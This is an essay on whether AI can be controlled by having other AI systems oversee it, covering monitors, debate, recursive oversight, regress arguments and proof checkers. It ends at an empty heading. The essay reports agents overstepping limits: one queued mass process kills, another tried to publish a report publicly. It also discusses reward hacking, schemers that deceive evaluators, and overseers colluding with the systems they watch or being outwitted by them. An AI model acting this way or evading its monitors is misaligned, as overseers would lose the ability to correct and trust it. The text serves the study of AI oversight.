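# Whether AI can be controlled by setting other AI against it

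## Why use AI to oversee AI, and what forms does it take?

AI-versus-AI control uses one AI system to restrain, expose or defeat another. In the simplest kind, a program reads what an AI assistant is about to do and stops steps that look harmful. Other schemes have two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, or use an already trusted system to check a newer, stronger one. Proponents expect AI systems to outgrow human supervision. These schemes share an old difficulty, because the checker is also an AI system and somebody has to keep it in check too.

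Control is people's ability to keep a system within the limits they set, and to correct or stop it. Alignment, which is easily confused with control, means that the system actually aims at what its developers intend. A bank controls its tellers with cash counts and cameras whether or not they are honest, because it cannot observe honesty directly. AI alignment is also hard to verify. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, roughly defines an aligned system as one that pursues the objectives people would want it to pursue if they fully understood its actions and reasoning. He points out that nobody knows how to test for this, partly because people do not know what they would want if they understood much more than they do.

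The overseer is the AI system or person that checks, judges, trains or blocks another system, called the overseen system. The overseen system is usually the more capable of the two, and the capability gap is how much more capable it is. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let weaker people or systems supervise stronger ones.

### Why people alone are not enough

An AI agent works through a task by itself, running programs, browsing websites and sending messages, sometimes for hours. To oversee one, people need to be able to tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls the degree to which they can do this "monitorability".

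People who review an AI's actions soon lose attention. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask its user by default for permission before it ran commands, and a developer could get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. The company then hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced the text of one request partway through each tester's session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

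These testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that did better, so a developer guarding her own files might well beat 13.6%. But the behaviour of real users supports the same conclusion. Some 62% had at some point turned the requests off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer directly. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. People evidently can push back when requests are infrequent and readable, but they cannot bring that care to every command.

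The speed of AI agents makes this worse. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A person reading the log an hour later would have been too late to prevent the damage.

Another reason to use AI to oversee AI is opacity. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) that learning systems go on changing after their release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines in ways that no person can follow, especially in real time. They cited three reasons, from the scholar Jenna Burrell, why an algorithm may be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, the public lacks the training to understand it, or it has grown so large that its own programmers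 cannot follow it. Disclosure would help with secrecy and education with the lack of training, but neither does much about scale.

The hardest problem arises when people can see all of an AI's work and still cannot judge it. Karnofsky illustrates this in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022) with an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult. The child must hire a grown-up to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, based only on an interview or work trial the child devises. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who will please the child now at the expense of the child's later interests, and some are schemers who want the money. A schemer who is cleverer than the child will give the same answers as a saint, so a harder interview written by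 the child does not solve the problem.

A supervisor's poor judgement lets bad work through and also affects training, because developers train AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour that looks good to a supervisor. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that writes a program which quietly tampers with its test environment to make its performance seem better than it is. If the supervisor misses this and rewards the result, the training reinforces the habit of finding things that supervisors miss.

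An AI overseer might do better than a human one for two reasons. First, it does not tire, and developers can run as many copies as the work requires, so oversight can grow along with the systems being overseen. Second, it could catch a lie that people miss without being superhuman at everything. It needs only the particular abilities, different from human ones, that let the overseen system see the opening for the lie, and an overseer built in much the same way may well have them. However, systems that reason alike may also find it easier to cooperate against the people who set them to check each other.

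### The main forms

A blocking monitor reads each action that the overseen system proposes and either allows or stops it. When a Claude agent inside Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked the attempt, and the user could choose what happened next. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking a person about each action. Anthropic's assistant Claude Duet works in people's accounts while they are away and reads web pages that may contain an attacker's hidden instructions, so its action check runs outside the model that does the task, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports. Anthropic also prohibits Duet from trading securities or moving money between bank accounts even if the user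 approves, so these actions need no judgement from the monitor.

A critic reads another AI system's answer, plan or program and tells a person what is wrong with it, but has no power to stop anything. If an AI system summarises a long drug trial and leaves out a side effect, the critic points out the omission and gives the page number so that the person can check. Much depends on what each system is rewarded for. In the arrangement Karnofsky describes, the overseen system is rewarded for answers that people rate highly, while the critic is rewarded for making a convincing case that a highly rated answer is misleading. He cites an early experiment in which people rated an AI system's answers more accurately when they had critiques the system had written of its own work.

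In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, which can be a person or a third AI system, and the winner receives the reward. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a four-hundred-page contract lets the supplier raise its prices. Each system can quote clauses and gains by exposing the other's misquotations, so the judge may have to read only the few disputed lines. In its strict form, debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The design relies on this to keep the two sides from helping each other.

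In recursive oversight, people check a modest AI system as thoroughly as they can, use it to help check or train a somewhat stronger one, and repeat. For example, a developer might have last year's model, whose habits its staff know from long use, review code written by this year's model. Karnofsky suggests that when developers examine a stronger system they are less sure of, they include among the reviewers systems in which they have gained real confidence. He also advises small steps, so that a developer never has a poorly understood system vastly more powerful than the ones it has had for longer and trusts more. A related technique, task decomposition, breaks a hard job into pieces small enough for a given supervisor to assess.

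Defending against someone else's AI differs from overseeing your own. A hospital may use an AI system to find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker's AI system finds them. The hospital didn't train the attacking system and can't inspect it, reward it or switch it off, so "overseer" only loosely describes the defending system. Karnofsky imagines a cautious company that releases safe systems widely. Those systems patch security holes, help governments watch for dangerous activity, and compete for the money and influence that an unsafe system would need. For this to work, he says, the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones, and he expects the power required to keep changing.

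### Where the idea came from

Etzioni and Etzioni wrote before today's language models existed, and their main example was self-driving cars. They observed that every society has supervisors, accountants and school principals, and argued that AI needed an equivalent second layer to oversee it, which they named AI Guardians. One kind, an interrogator, would work out why a fleet of drones kept crashing, and another, an auditor, would examine the treatment decisions that hospital software helps to make. A monitor in a self-driving car would make sure that the car did not learn to speed from human drivers. An enforcer would warn a military contractor about repeated break-ins to its computers and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its clients or suspend its clearance. The ethics bot, which was least like the others, would infer a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and steer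 that person's devices accordingly.

Etzioni and Etzioni thought a guardian AI has to be capable enough that the system it guards cannot outwit or short-circuit it, which may be a much lower requirement than being cleverer than that system. They compared the guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the wiring and appliances it protects, yet is quite reliable and can be tripped by a person in an emergency.

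They also asked who will guard the guardians. They expected manufacturers, owners, courts and law enforcement each to choose and deploy their own. They also thought every AI system, guardians included, should have an on/off switch, and that the people who build and use the technology should hold final authority over it because they bear the responsibility for it. The principle is hard to dispute, but it fits poorly with their own premise that no person can keep track of what a learning system is doing. People need a reason to switch a system off, and on this account that reason would often have to come from a guardian.

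Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the idea part of the debate about much more powerful systems. His *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes three hopes. Digital neuroscience would let people read a system's aims from its internal workings instead of guessing them from its behaviour. Limited AI would restrict what systems know or how far ahead they plan. AI checks and balances would have some systems critique, supervise and even rewrite others, so that human interests might win out even if no single system was safe. The hopes support one another, because a critic that can read another system's internals has better evidence, and a limited system may make a safer overseer.

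Karnofsky saw two ways in which checks and balances could fail. The AI systems might coordinate against people. An auditor, for instance, might keep quiet about the most important problems it finds. Or the arguments between the systems might become too hard for people to referee. If the eight-year-old asks one adult to look for signs that another is lying, and the two adults then accuse each other, Karnofsky thought it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out who is right. In his longer essay he added that either problem might appear only once the systems can do and see many things that people cannot, so early success would prove little. But he argued that the checks need not be airtight, because even a small rise in the chance of getting caught could greatly reduce what a system gains by deception.

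Leading AI laboratories now use AI to monitor their own AI agents. At OpenAI, one AI model reviews what the agents do, an investigative agent looks into what the reviewer finds, and people respond (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). By November 2026, this monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At Anthropic, a monitor that can block an agent's actions is the default for all internal use of Claude Code.

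## What is the argument that an AI overseer inherits the control problem?

Etzioni and Etzioni left the last word to people, who would hold an off switch for every AI system, guardians included. Critics of AI-versus-AI control doubt that people could use the switch well against a very capable guardian. Their objection is the inheritance argument: people who set one AI system to control another must then control the second system, which is the problem they started with. It has four premises:

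1. People cannot control the overseen system by themselves.
2. Only an AI system about as capable as the overseen system could keep it under control.
3. People cannot control any system that capable by themselves.
4. An overseer gives people control over another system only if people control the overseer.

Conclusion: an AI overseer cannot give people control over the overseen system.

If people must control a single overseer without help, the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise. Most proponents of AI oversight accept premise 1, because it is their reason for wanting an AI overseer. Cotra's story of the eight-year-old heir illustrates premise 3. If a child cannot judge one adult and hires a second to judge the first, the child then has two adults to judge.

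The argument also covers AI systems that help with safety research. The article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, in the online publication Transformer, reports that given a description of an experiment and some human supervision, current language models can write the code, run it and plot the results. A developer who relies on that work has to trust the system that did it, much as one who relies on an AI monitor has to trust the monitor.

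### Three versions

In the regress version of the argument, the overseer needs a controller, that controller needs another, and so on. Suppose a developer has system B check the code that system A writes. If nobody can tell whether B reports honestly, the developer adds C to check B, and then needs something to check C. The chain has to stop somewhere, and only people can oversee the last system, though they built the chain because they could not oversee A themselves.

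An AI overseer can inherit the control problem even if the chain of overseers is finite. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) models an observer by the differences it can and cannot detect, which ranks some observers as sharper than others. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a chain of ever sharper evaluators reaches the top of this ranking in finitely many steps. But the model doesn't show that any actual agent is at the top, and anyone who claimed to have found one would be less sharp than the agent they were judging.

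In the model, there is also a limit to what a less perceptive observer can learn about a more perceptive one. Suppose a colour-blind buyer hires a fruit sorter. If the sorter puts two apples that look identical to the buyer into different boxes, the buyer learns that the sorter can see a difference. If both apples go into one box, the buyer cannot tell whether the sorter saw no difference or concealed one. People who want an overseer because it notices more than they do are in the buyer's position.

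Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves a formal version of the regress in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He defines AGI as AI general enough to compute anything a computer can and to rewrite itself, and he considers a tower of such systems, each supervising the one below. Every certificate the tower issues depends on the highest supervisor remaining correct as it changes. He uses results on what no algorithm can decide to prove that no algorithm can certify this in advance, however tall the tower is. The theorem is about guarantees for systems that keep rewriting themselves, so a developer could still freeze an overseer, test it for a month and accept the remaining risk.

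In the dilemma version of the argument, an overseer strong enough to work is as dangerous as its target, and the target will outwit an overseer weak enough to be safe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor can inspect only part of what a stronger system does, so a violation can occur entirely in the part it can't see. He also argues that a supervisor strong enough to inspect everything is itself a general system that nobody can certify. He places debate and two forms of recursive oversight on a spectrum between these extremes and says the spectrum has "no safe interior".

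*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, supports the dilemma with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as wide a range of responses as the system it controls. A goalkeeper who can dive only to the left will not stop shots to the right. But a controller can still be simpler than the system, because it has to match only the differences that matter to the outcome. The household circuit breaker in Etzioni and Etzioni's comparison has a single response, cutting the power, and that deals with every overload.

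In the alliance version of the argument, the overseer is strong enough for the job, but it and its target both do better by cooperating than by serving people. Two AI auditors, for example, might each stay silent about the other's shortcuts. *Godzilla strategies*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, likens using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. He says the two might strike a bargain without communicating, by each predicting how the other reasons. Even without a bargain, he adds, their contest could settle into a state that neither side gains by leaving and that happens to be bad for people. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had already dismissed "communities of AIs" with no trustworthy members.

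A reply to one version of the argument may not answer the others. If people could fully inspect the last overseer in a chain, the regress would end, but that overseer might be too weak to catch anything. An overseer that was both strong and safe by itself would resolve the dilemma, but someone would still have to show that it would not collude with its target.

### Yampolskiy on many AI systems

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most sweeping case, arguing in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) that people can never fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a method that could control it could also control anything easier. He considers only one such system at a time because "multiple AIs are harder to make safe, not easier", so if nobody can make one safe, he sees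 no need to analyse a world with many. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), keeps the quoted sentence.

He gives no argument for it there, and the inference relies on an unsupported assumption that a group of systems is safe only if each member would be safe alone. Some banks require two clerks to turn separate keys to open a vault. The second clerk is another potential thief, but theft is harder because a thief needs a partner. Whether a second AI system adds danger likewise depends on what it can do. Two superintelligences acting freely in the world are plausibly harder to make safe than one, but this doesn't show that adding a system that can only veto the first one's actions would make safety harder.

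Yampolskiy comes closer to the inheritance argument when he discusses why so many researchers assume that control is possible. He finds no evidence that a less intelligent agent can indefinitely control a more intelligent one, so he concludes that whatever controls a superhuman system must be at least as smart as that system. He calls this a "Catch 22". People would need a hierarchy of ever more capable controllers, "leading to infinite regress", and they would need a well-controlled super-superintelligence before they could design a controlled superintelligence. This passage combines the regress with one half of the dilemma, and it depends entirely on the claim that a controller must match the general intelligence of the system it controls.

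Yampolskiy supports his wider thesis with impossibility results from a dozen fields. One, by the physicist David Wolpert, bears directly on setting AI against AI. It states that "no two distinguishable devices can control each other". This rules out a pair in which each fully controls the other, but it does not rule out a monitor that can stop an agent while the agent has no access to the monitor. Yampolskiy also cites Wolpert's result that no infallible all-purpose controller can exist, which likewise rules out only perfect control.

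These objections do not resolve Yampolskiy's practical worry that every safety mechanism gives attackers something new to attack and adds code that can fail. For instance, a feature that makes a system accept correction from its developers could give an intruder a back door. An AI overseer is a large piece of software that reads whatever its target writes, so its developers have to ask whether it removes more risk than it adds.

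How much this counts against AI overseers depends on the standard they have to meet. Yampolskiy wants certainty, because he thinks partial safety means nothing when humanity's survival is at stake. Yet he concludes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is a lot better than doing nothing. He also recommends research into collections of powerful but narrow AI systems, each easier to control than a general one, which together might do a general system's work. So he objects to having many superintelligences but leaves room for a larger number of limited systems.

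### Gans's recursive control problem

Yampolskiy's collection of definitions of the control problem includes a "recursive" one from the economist Joshua Gans, who had drawn a much more hopeful conclusion from it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all available resources into them. Gans asks whether such an AI would want the power it needs to do that.

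His setting is a "jungle economy", a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which ownership depends on power instead of trade. A stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns and loses nothing by doing so. People's strengths run from 0 to 1, a person of strength *s* owns *f*(*s*) units of a resource, and the AI owns nothing at first. If the AI is stronger than everybody, and would still have a use for more when it owned nearly everything, it takes everything.

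In Gans's model, a newly built AI has no strength but can buy it. Strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) and lets the AI seize the holdings of everyone weaker than *y*. These holdings are the sum of *f*(*s*) from 0 to *y*, so the AI ends up with that sum minus *c*(*y*). If each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, the AI keeps buying until it is the strongest, funding each increase from what it has already seized.

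Suppose people's holdings total one unit and are spread evenly. If reaching strength *y* costs the AI *y*²/4 units, it nets 0.44 units at strength 0.5 and 0.75 at strength 1, so it takes everything. If the cost is *y*² instead, the AI does best by stopping at 0.5, where it nets 0.25 units and the stronger half of the population loses nothing.

Gans then argues that someone who switches on an AI has a control problem exactly when the AI has different interests from its maker, is more powerful than its maker, and wants more than its maker and everyone weaker than its maker own between them. When all three conditions hold, the maker loses everything.

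The maker in this definition need not be a person. A paperclip AI that builds a stronger helper could lose control of it just as people could lose control of the paperclip AI. Gans calls this a recursive control problem, and his result depends on two assumptions. The first, A1, is that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals. He bases this on the old economic argument that specialists do better work. The second, A2, is that gaining power requires capabilities for accumulating power. Together they imply that a paperclip AI that wants more power has to switch on a separate AI that specialises in getting it.

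Proposition 3 is that no AI will activate a helper whose only goal is power unless that AI is also a power accumulator. In the proof, the paperclip AI has strength 0, so the helper is the stronger of the two once active, and it spends every resource on becoming stronger. A rule that the helper must hand over whatever it does not spend on power would yield nothing, because nothing would be left over. The paperclip AI would make some paperclips without the helper and none with it, so it does not activate the helper.

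The paperclip AI will activate a research AI, which finds better ways of turning material into paperclips, because the research AI does not seize anything and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI will not activate an AI that accumulates power, for the same reason that the paperclip AI will not. Gans concludes that a person who activates a paperclip AI can expect it to remain under control, that it will get its resources by voluntary trade, and that its existence cannot leave people worse off.

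This turns the inheritance argument to people's advantage, because if control problems pass from maker to helper, they should deter AIs from building helpers too. But the proof assumes the helper is certain to keep everything for itself, and a small doubt about that can reverse the choice. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips alone, or a million with a helper that has a 1% chance of staying loyal. Building the helper yields 10,000 paperclips on average, so an AI that maximises the expected number will build it. Many people are building powerful AI under a similar temptation.

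Gans considers whether a superintelligent AI might write a better contract for a helper AI than people can, with a goal such as "collect resources and hand them to me". He replies that the helper could never be sure it had finished, so it would stay switched on and keep gathering power in case its maker needed more, to its maker's detriment. He grants, though, that we canneasily rule out an AI having some advantage over people in controlling other AIs.

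The argument fails if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent. Gans calls this an integrated AI, one that changes as it learns but can still commit its later self to its original goals. It never has to trust another agent with power, so nothing deters it from seeking power, and the paperclip catastrophe is again a threat. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible and that AI researchers and philosophers should concentrate on the question. An integrated AI would have solved the alignment problem for its own goals, but that would not align it with people's goals.

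The inheritance argument shows that an overseer would meet Gans's condition about power, since an overseer that can overpower a system stronger than people is itself stronger than people. It does not show that the overseer would want something different from what its makers want, or more than they own. An overseer content with a fixed allowance of computing time would pose no control problem in Gans's sense, however strong it was. Such modest wants are hard to specify, though. Gans repeats Bostrom's point that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might use up endless resources recounting them.

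The model also assumes that agents cannot form coalitions to increase their power, so it excludes the possibility that several weaker overseers could together restrain a stronger system.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument uses "capable" in two senses. In premise 2 it means able to notice and stop what the overseen system does wrong. In premise 3 it means able to escape human control. A system can have the first ability without the second, just as a chess program can beat every living player without posing a control problem, because it only chooses moves. The conclusion follows only if the overseer and the overseen system need the same kind and degree of control.

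An AI overseer can be easier to control than the AI it oversees if it is able to do less. For example, a hospital might use an AI agent to write prescriptions and a monitor that can only hold a prescription back for a pharmacist. The agent can hurt a patient by itself, while the monitor can fail only by passing a bad prescription or delaying a good one. The hospital can test the monitor on thousands of old prescriptions that pharmacists have already judged, which is a much smaller task than establishing what an agent with access to the whole records system might do. This advantage shrinks as the work gets harder, and if no pharmacist can evaluate a treatment, the hospital has no old answers to test the monitor against.

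An imperfect monitor can still reduce the danger. If the agent writes one dangerous prescription in every thousand and the monitor misses a tenth of the dangerous ones, then only one dangerous prescription gets through for every ten thousand written, a tenfold reduction. This calculation holds only while the agent's dangerous prescriptions are no likelier than average to be ones the monitor misses, and an agent that learned what the monitor misses could undo the reduction. An overseer may also not need to work forever. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot control a superintelligence permanently, but a developer may need an overseer to work for only a year, until a better one is ready.

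In *Godzilla strategies*, Wentworth objects that people turn to an AI overseer because they cannot notice the relevant problems without it, so if the overseer goes wrong, they will probably not notice that either. He expects something to go wrong in any such plan and thinks the error would be unrecoverable. The objection is serious when nobody can check the overseer's judgements. It is weaker when people find out about errors afterwards, as they would if a patient reacted badly to a drug, though a single undetected error in a very powerful system might leave no chance to learn from it.

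Several readers responded to Wentworth by pointing to computers. Engineers routinely use software to detect faults in the hardware it runs on, and they build reliable machines from unreliable parts by storing extra copies of data or check digits. Wentworth replied that error correction rests on a mature mathematical theory of information, which engineers can use to work out what kinds of error a code will catch, and that AI alignment has nothing comparable. He added that if people could read an AI system's internals well enough to trust an overseer, that ability would provide most of the assurance and the overseer would add little. His reply is persuasive about guarantees but weaker about labor, since even people with excellent tools for reading a system would need something to apply them to millions of actions a day.

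Premise 4 is also open to doubt. An overseer that shared people's aims might restrain a dangerous system on their behalf even if they could not control the overseer. Yampolskiy discusses the example of babies, who cannot control their far more capable parents but are usually looked after by them. He answers, correctly, that the babies are cared for but not in charge. An aligned overseer might likewise keep people safe without giving them control. People would also have to establish that the overseer was aligned, and they could not correct the mistake if they were wrong.

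Researchers have proposed three main ways around the argument. First, the overseer could be simpler than its target, contrary to premise 2. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI guardrails of this kind, which would block another system's actions without acting as agents themselves. Second, people could set rival AIs against each other and trust neither, contrary to premise 4, provided that each rival gains by exposing the other and needs people's approval to win. Third, people could extend trust in small steps, as in the recursive oversight that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to quantify. This approach relies on the word "about" in premise 2. If each overseer can be slightly less capable than the system it checks, a long enough chain might reach down to an overseer that people can control by themselves.

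## Can the overseer be simpler and easier to control than the system it oversees?

If an overseer can do its job while being much simpler than the system it checks, people may be able to control it by themselves, and premise 2 of the inheritance argument is false. A theorem about computers seems to rule this out, because an AI overseer is a program, and no program can tell, for every other program, whether running it will do harm.

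### What no program can decide

The theorem builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program C that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If H predicts that it would finish, C runs forever; otherwise, C stops. When C reads its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about C and cannot exist.

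*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) extended this result to harm. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker and wants to know whether some program T ever finishes. They write a second program that runs T in isolation, so that T itself can do no harm, and then does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker's answer also tells them whether T finishes. Since this would work for every T, a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

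Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no program can correctly decide in every case whether another program has it. This holds even for a simple property, such as whether a login program accepts exactly one password.

Both theorems concern checkers that are right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The second requirement makes containment impossible. Without it, a checker could prevent all harm by refusing every program. A more useful checker passes the programs it can verify and refuses the rest, including some harmless ones. It can also check properties of a program's text, which Rice's theorem does not cover. For example, a simple checker can establish that a program contains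 no command for sending data over a network. If the computer offers no other way to send data, the program cannot leak any. The checker will also refuse a program that contains the command but would never use it.

To show how hard such questions are, Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, nobody had been able to work out whether some forty programs with five internal states would stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for all five-state programs with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but the collaboration only had to solve it for a limited class of programs.

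Alfonseca and colleagues considered this solution and rejected it. They accepted that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling programs. But a superintelligent machine would run programs of any kind and take in the state of the whole world, and people would want it to do so to help with epidemics and poverty. This is a good argument against verifying the whole machine in advance, but an overseer could check each output instead. Suppose a very clever AI system plans a day's insulin for a hospital pump. Nobody can prove what plan it will produce, but the plan is a list of twenty-four hourly doses, and a few lines of code can reject any list with a dose above the patient's limit.

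Checking outputs is much harder when the harm depends on how the world responds, as with a persuasive letter or a new molecule. That is mainly because we don't know enough about people and biology, and the halting problem adds little to the difficulty. Even a superintelligent overseer could not decide every case of the halting problem, so its undecidability gives no reason to think that an overseer must be as capable as the system it oversees.

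Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody can prove opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones with good reason. They were unsure whether such practical confidence would carry over to superintelligence. Their theorem limits people's ability "to use one AI to guarantee a null catastrophic risk of another AI". In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts the theorem and concludes that developers should aim for small error rates and put their effort into detecting departures from expected behaviour.

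### How many responses an overseer needs

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs as wide a range of responses as its target, seems to count more directly against simple overseers. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) sets out the law by comparing the number of disturbances a controller faces with the number of responses it has. Suppose a ship's pilot has three rudder settings and faces twelve possible currents, and that under any one setting, each current puts the ship on a different course. Each course can then result from at most three currents, one for each setting, so even the best steering leaves at least four possible courses. To hold a single course in every current, the pilot would need twelve settings.

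If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Blocking does not meet this condition, because it gives many disturbances the same outcome. A mail filter that deletes a million different fraudulent messages produces the same outcome each time, as the circuit breaker does.

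A blocking overseer still has to tell good proposals from bad ones. Ashby pointed out that the information a controller receives limits how well it can do. A monitor that reads only the first line of each message will pass some fraudulent messages or delete some legitimate ones, however clever it is. So a blocking overseer can have very few responses, but it may need a lot of information about its target.

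The law matters more when doing nothing is dangerous. If an AI system is flying an aircraft, an overseer that only cuts off its commands could cause a crash, so the overseer needs a suitable response to each kind of emergency. The designers might add a plain autopilot that holds the aircraft level until a human pilot takes over, which would make blocking commands safe for a while. This kind of fallback isn't possible if no simpler system can do the AI system's task, even briefly.

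### Checking proofs

Some answers are much harder to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication, even if the person who supplied them is dishonest. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are also easier to check than to find. Each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, so a short program can check the proof without understanding its subject. One checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is 300 lines long, and its running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

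*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using a small checker to control programs written by untrusted AI. The AI system writes a program along with a proof that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. The checker, which no AI system may write, examines the proof, and the hardware refuses to run the program if the proof fails. Programs that come with such proofs are called proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1998. The paper would also apply this rule to machines other than ordinary computers. If a terrorist group designed a virus with AI help, the machine that makes DNA would not run without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not fly without one.

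A proof checker avoids the dilemma between a strong, dangerous overseer and a weak, useless one, because whether it accepts a proof doesn't depend on the ability or motives of the system that wrote it. Even a superintelligence cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker, and people can read all 300 lines of the checker.

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, their approach lacked an AI system good enough at finding proofs. The best automatic prover they cited could prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, all of which people had already proved. They expected rapid progress, partly because a long proof can be broken into shorter ones. If each step offers two choices, there are about a trillion candidates for a forty-step proof, but only about two million in total for two twenty-step proofs.

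They were right about the pace. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a particular value. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods took about 2ᶜⁿ steps, where *c* is below one, and the hypothesis was that nobody could bring *c* arbitrarily close to zero.

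In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a proof checked by Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found with no human input. Somebody who distrusted both companies and their models could still accept OpenAI's result after checking that Lean works and that it verified the right theorem.

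A formal theorem about 3-SAT needs a definition of a computing step, and the wording of that definition matters. If a program could multiply numbers of any length in one step, it could pack an enormous amount of work into a few multiplications. Lean would then correctly certify a "fast" method that was useless on a real computer. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades and have standard definitions that avoid it, so experts can read the theorem's statement and agree that it is the right one.

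Safety has no standard definition. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with advanced AI helping to make sure that they leave nothing out. But the inheritance argument applies again if people rely on an AI system to point out gaps they would have missed. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest beginning with easier requirements than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. Even a computer that met this requirement would let a thief log in with a stolen password.

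The same trouble arises with the insulin pump. A specification can set a maximum hourly dose, and a proof can guarantee that the software never exceeds it. But a specification that the pump must never harm the patient would need a formal model of the patient's body. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong blood sugar level, the pump can meet its specification and still injure the patient. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably accurate sensors among the problems still to solve.

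They also argue that only proof can guarantee control. Since any computer has finitely many states, they say, a safety property without a proof must be one that somebody can violate, and a malicious superintelligence may find out how. But a true statement about a finite machine may have only proofs too long for anybody to write down, so a system can be safe even if no one ever proves it. Their claim that control can't be guaranteed without proof is sounder, because people would have no proof that such a system was safe.

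Another limitation is that Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They would use AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Today's AI assistants are neural networks, so for now proof checking is most useful for their individual outputs, such as theorems and software. In another case, quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, an AI system had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. People can trust the theorem without trusting the system, but the proof does not show how the system would behave with access to a bank account.

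The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also shows the risk of guarantees that rest on assumptions. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis, so they no longer establish their conclusions, even though their reasoning was valid. Tegmark and Omohundro take their model of security from cryptography, where proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard. An AI system that found a fast way to solve that problem could defeat the protection even though the proof was still valid.

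### Narrow classifiers

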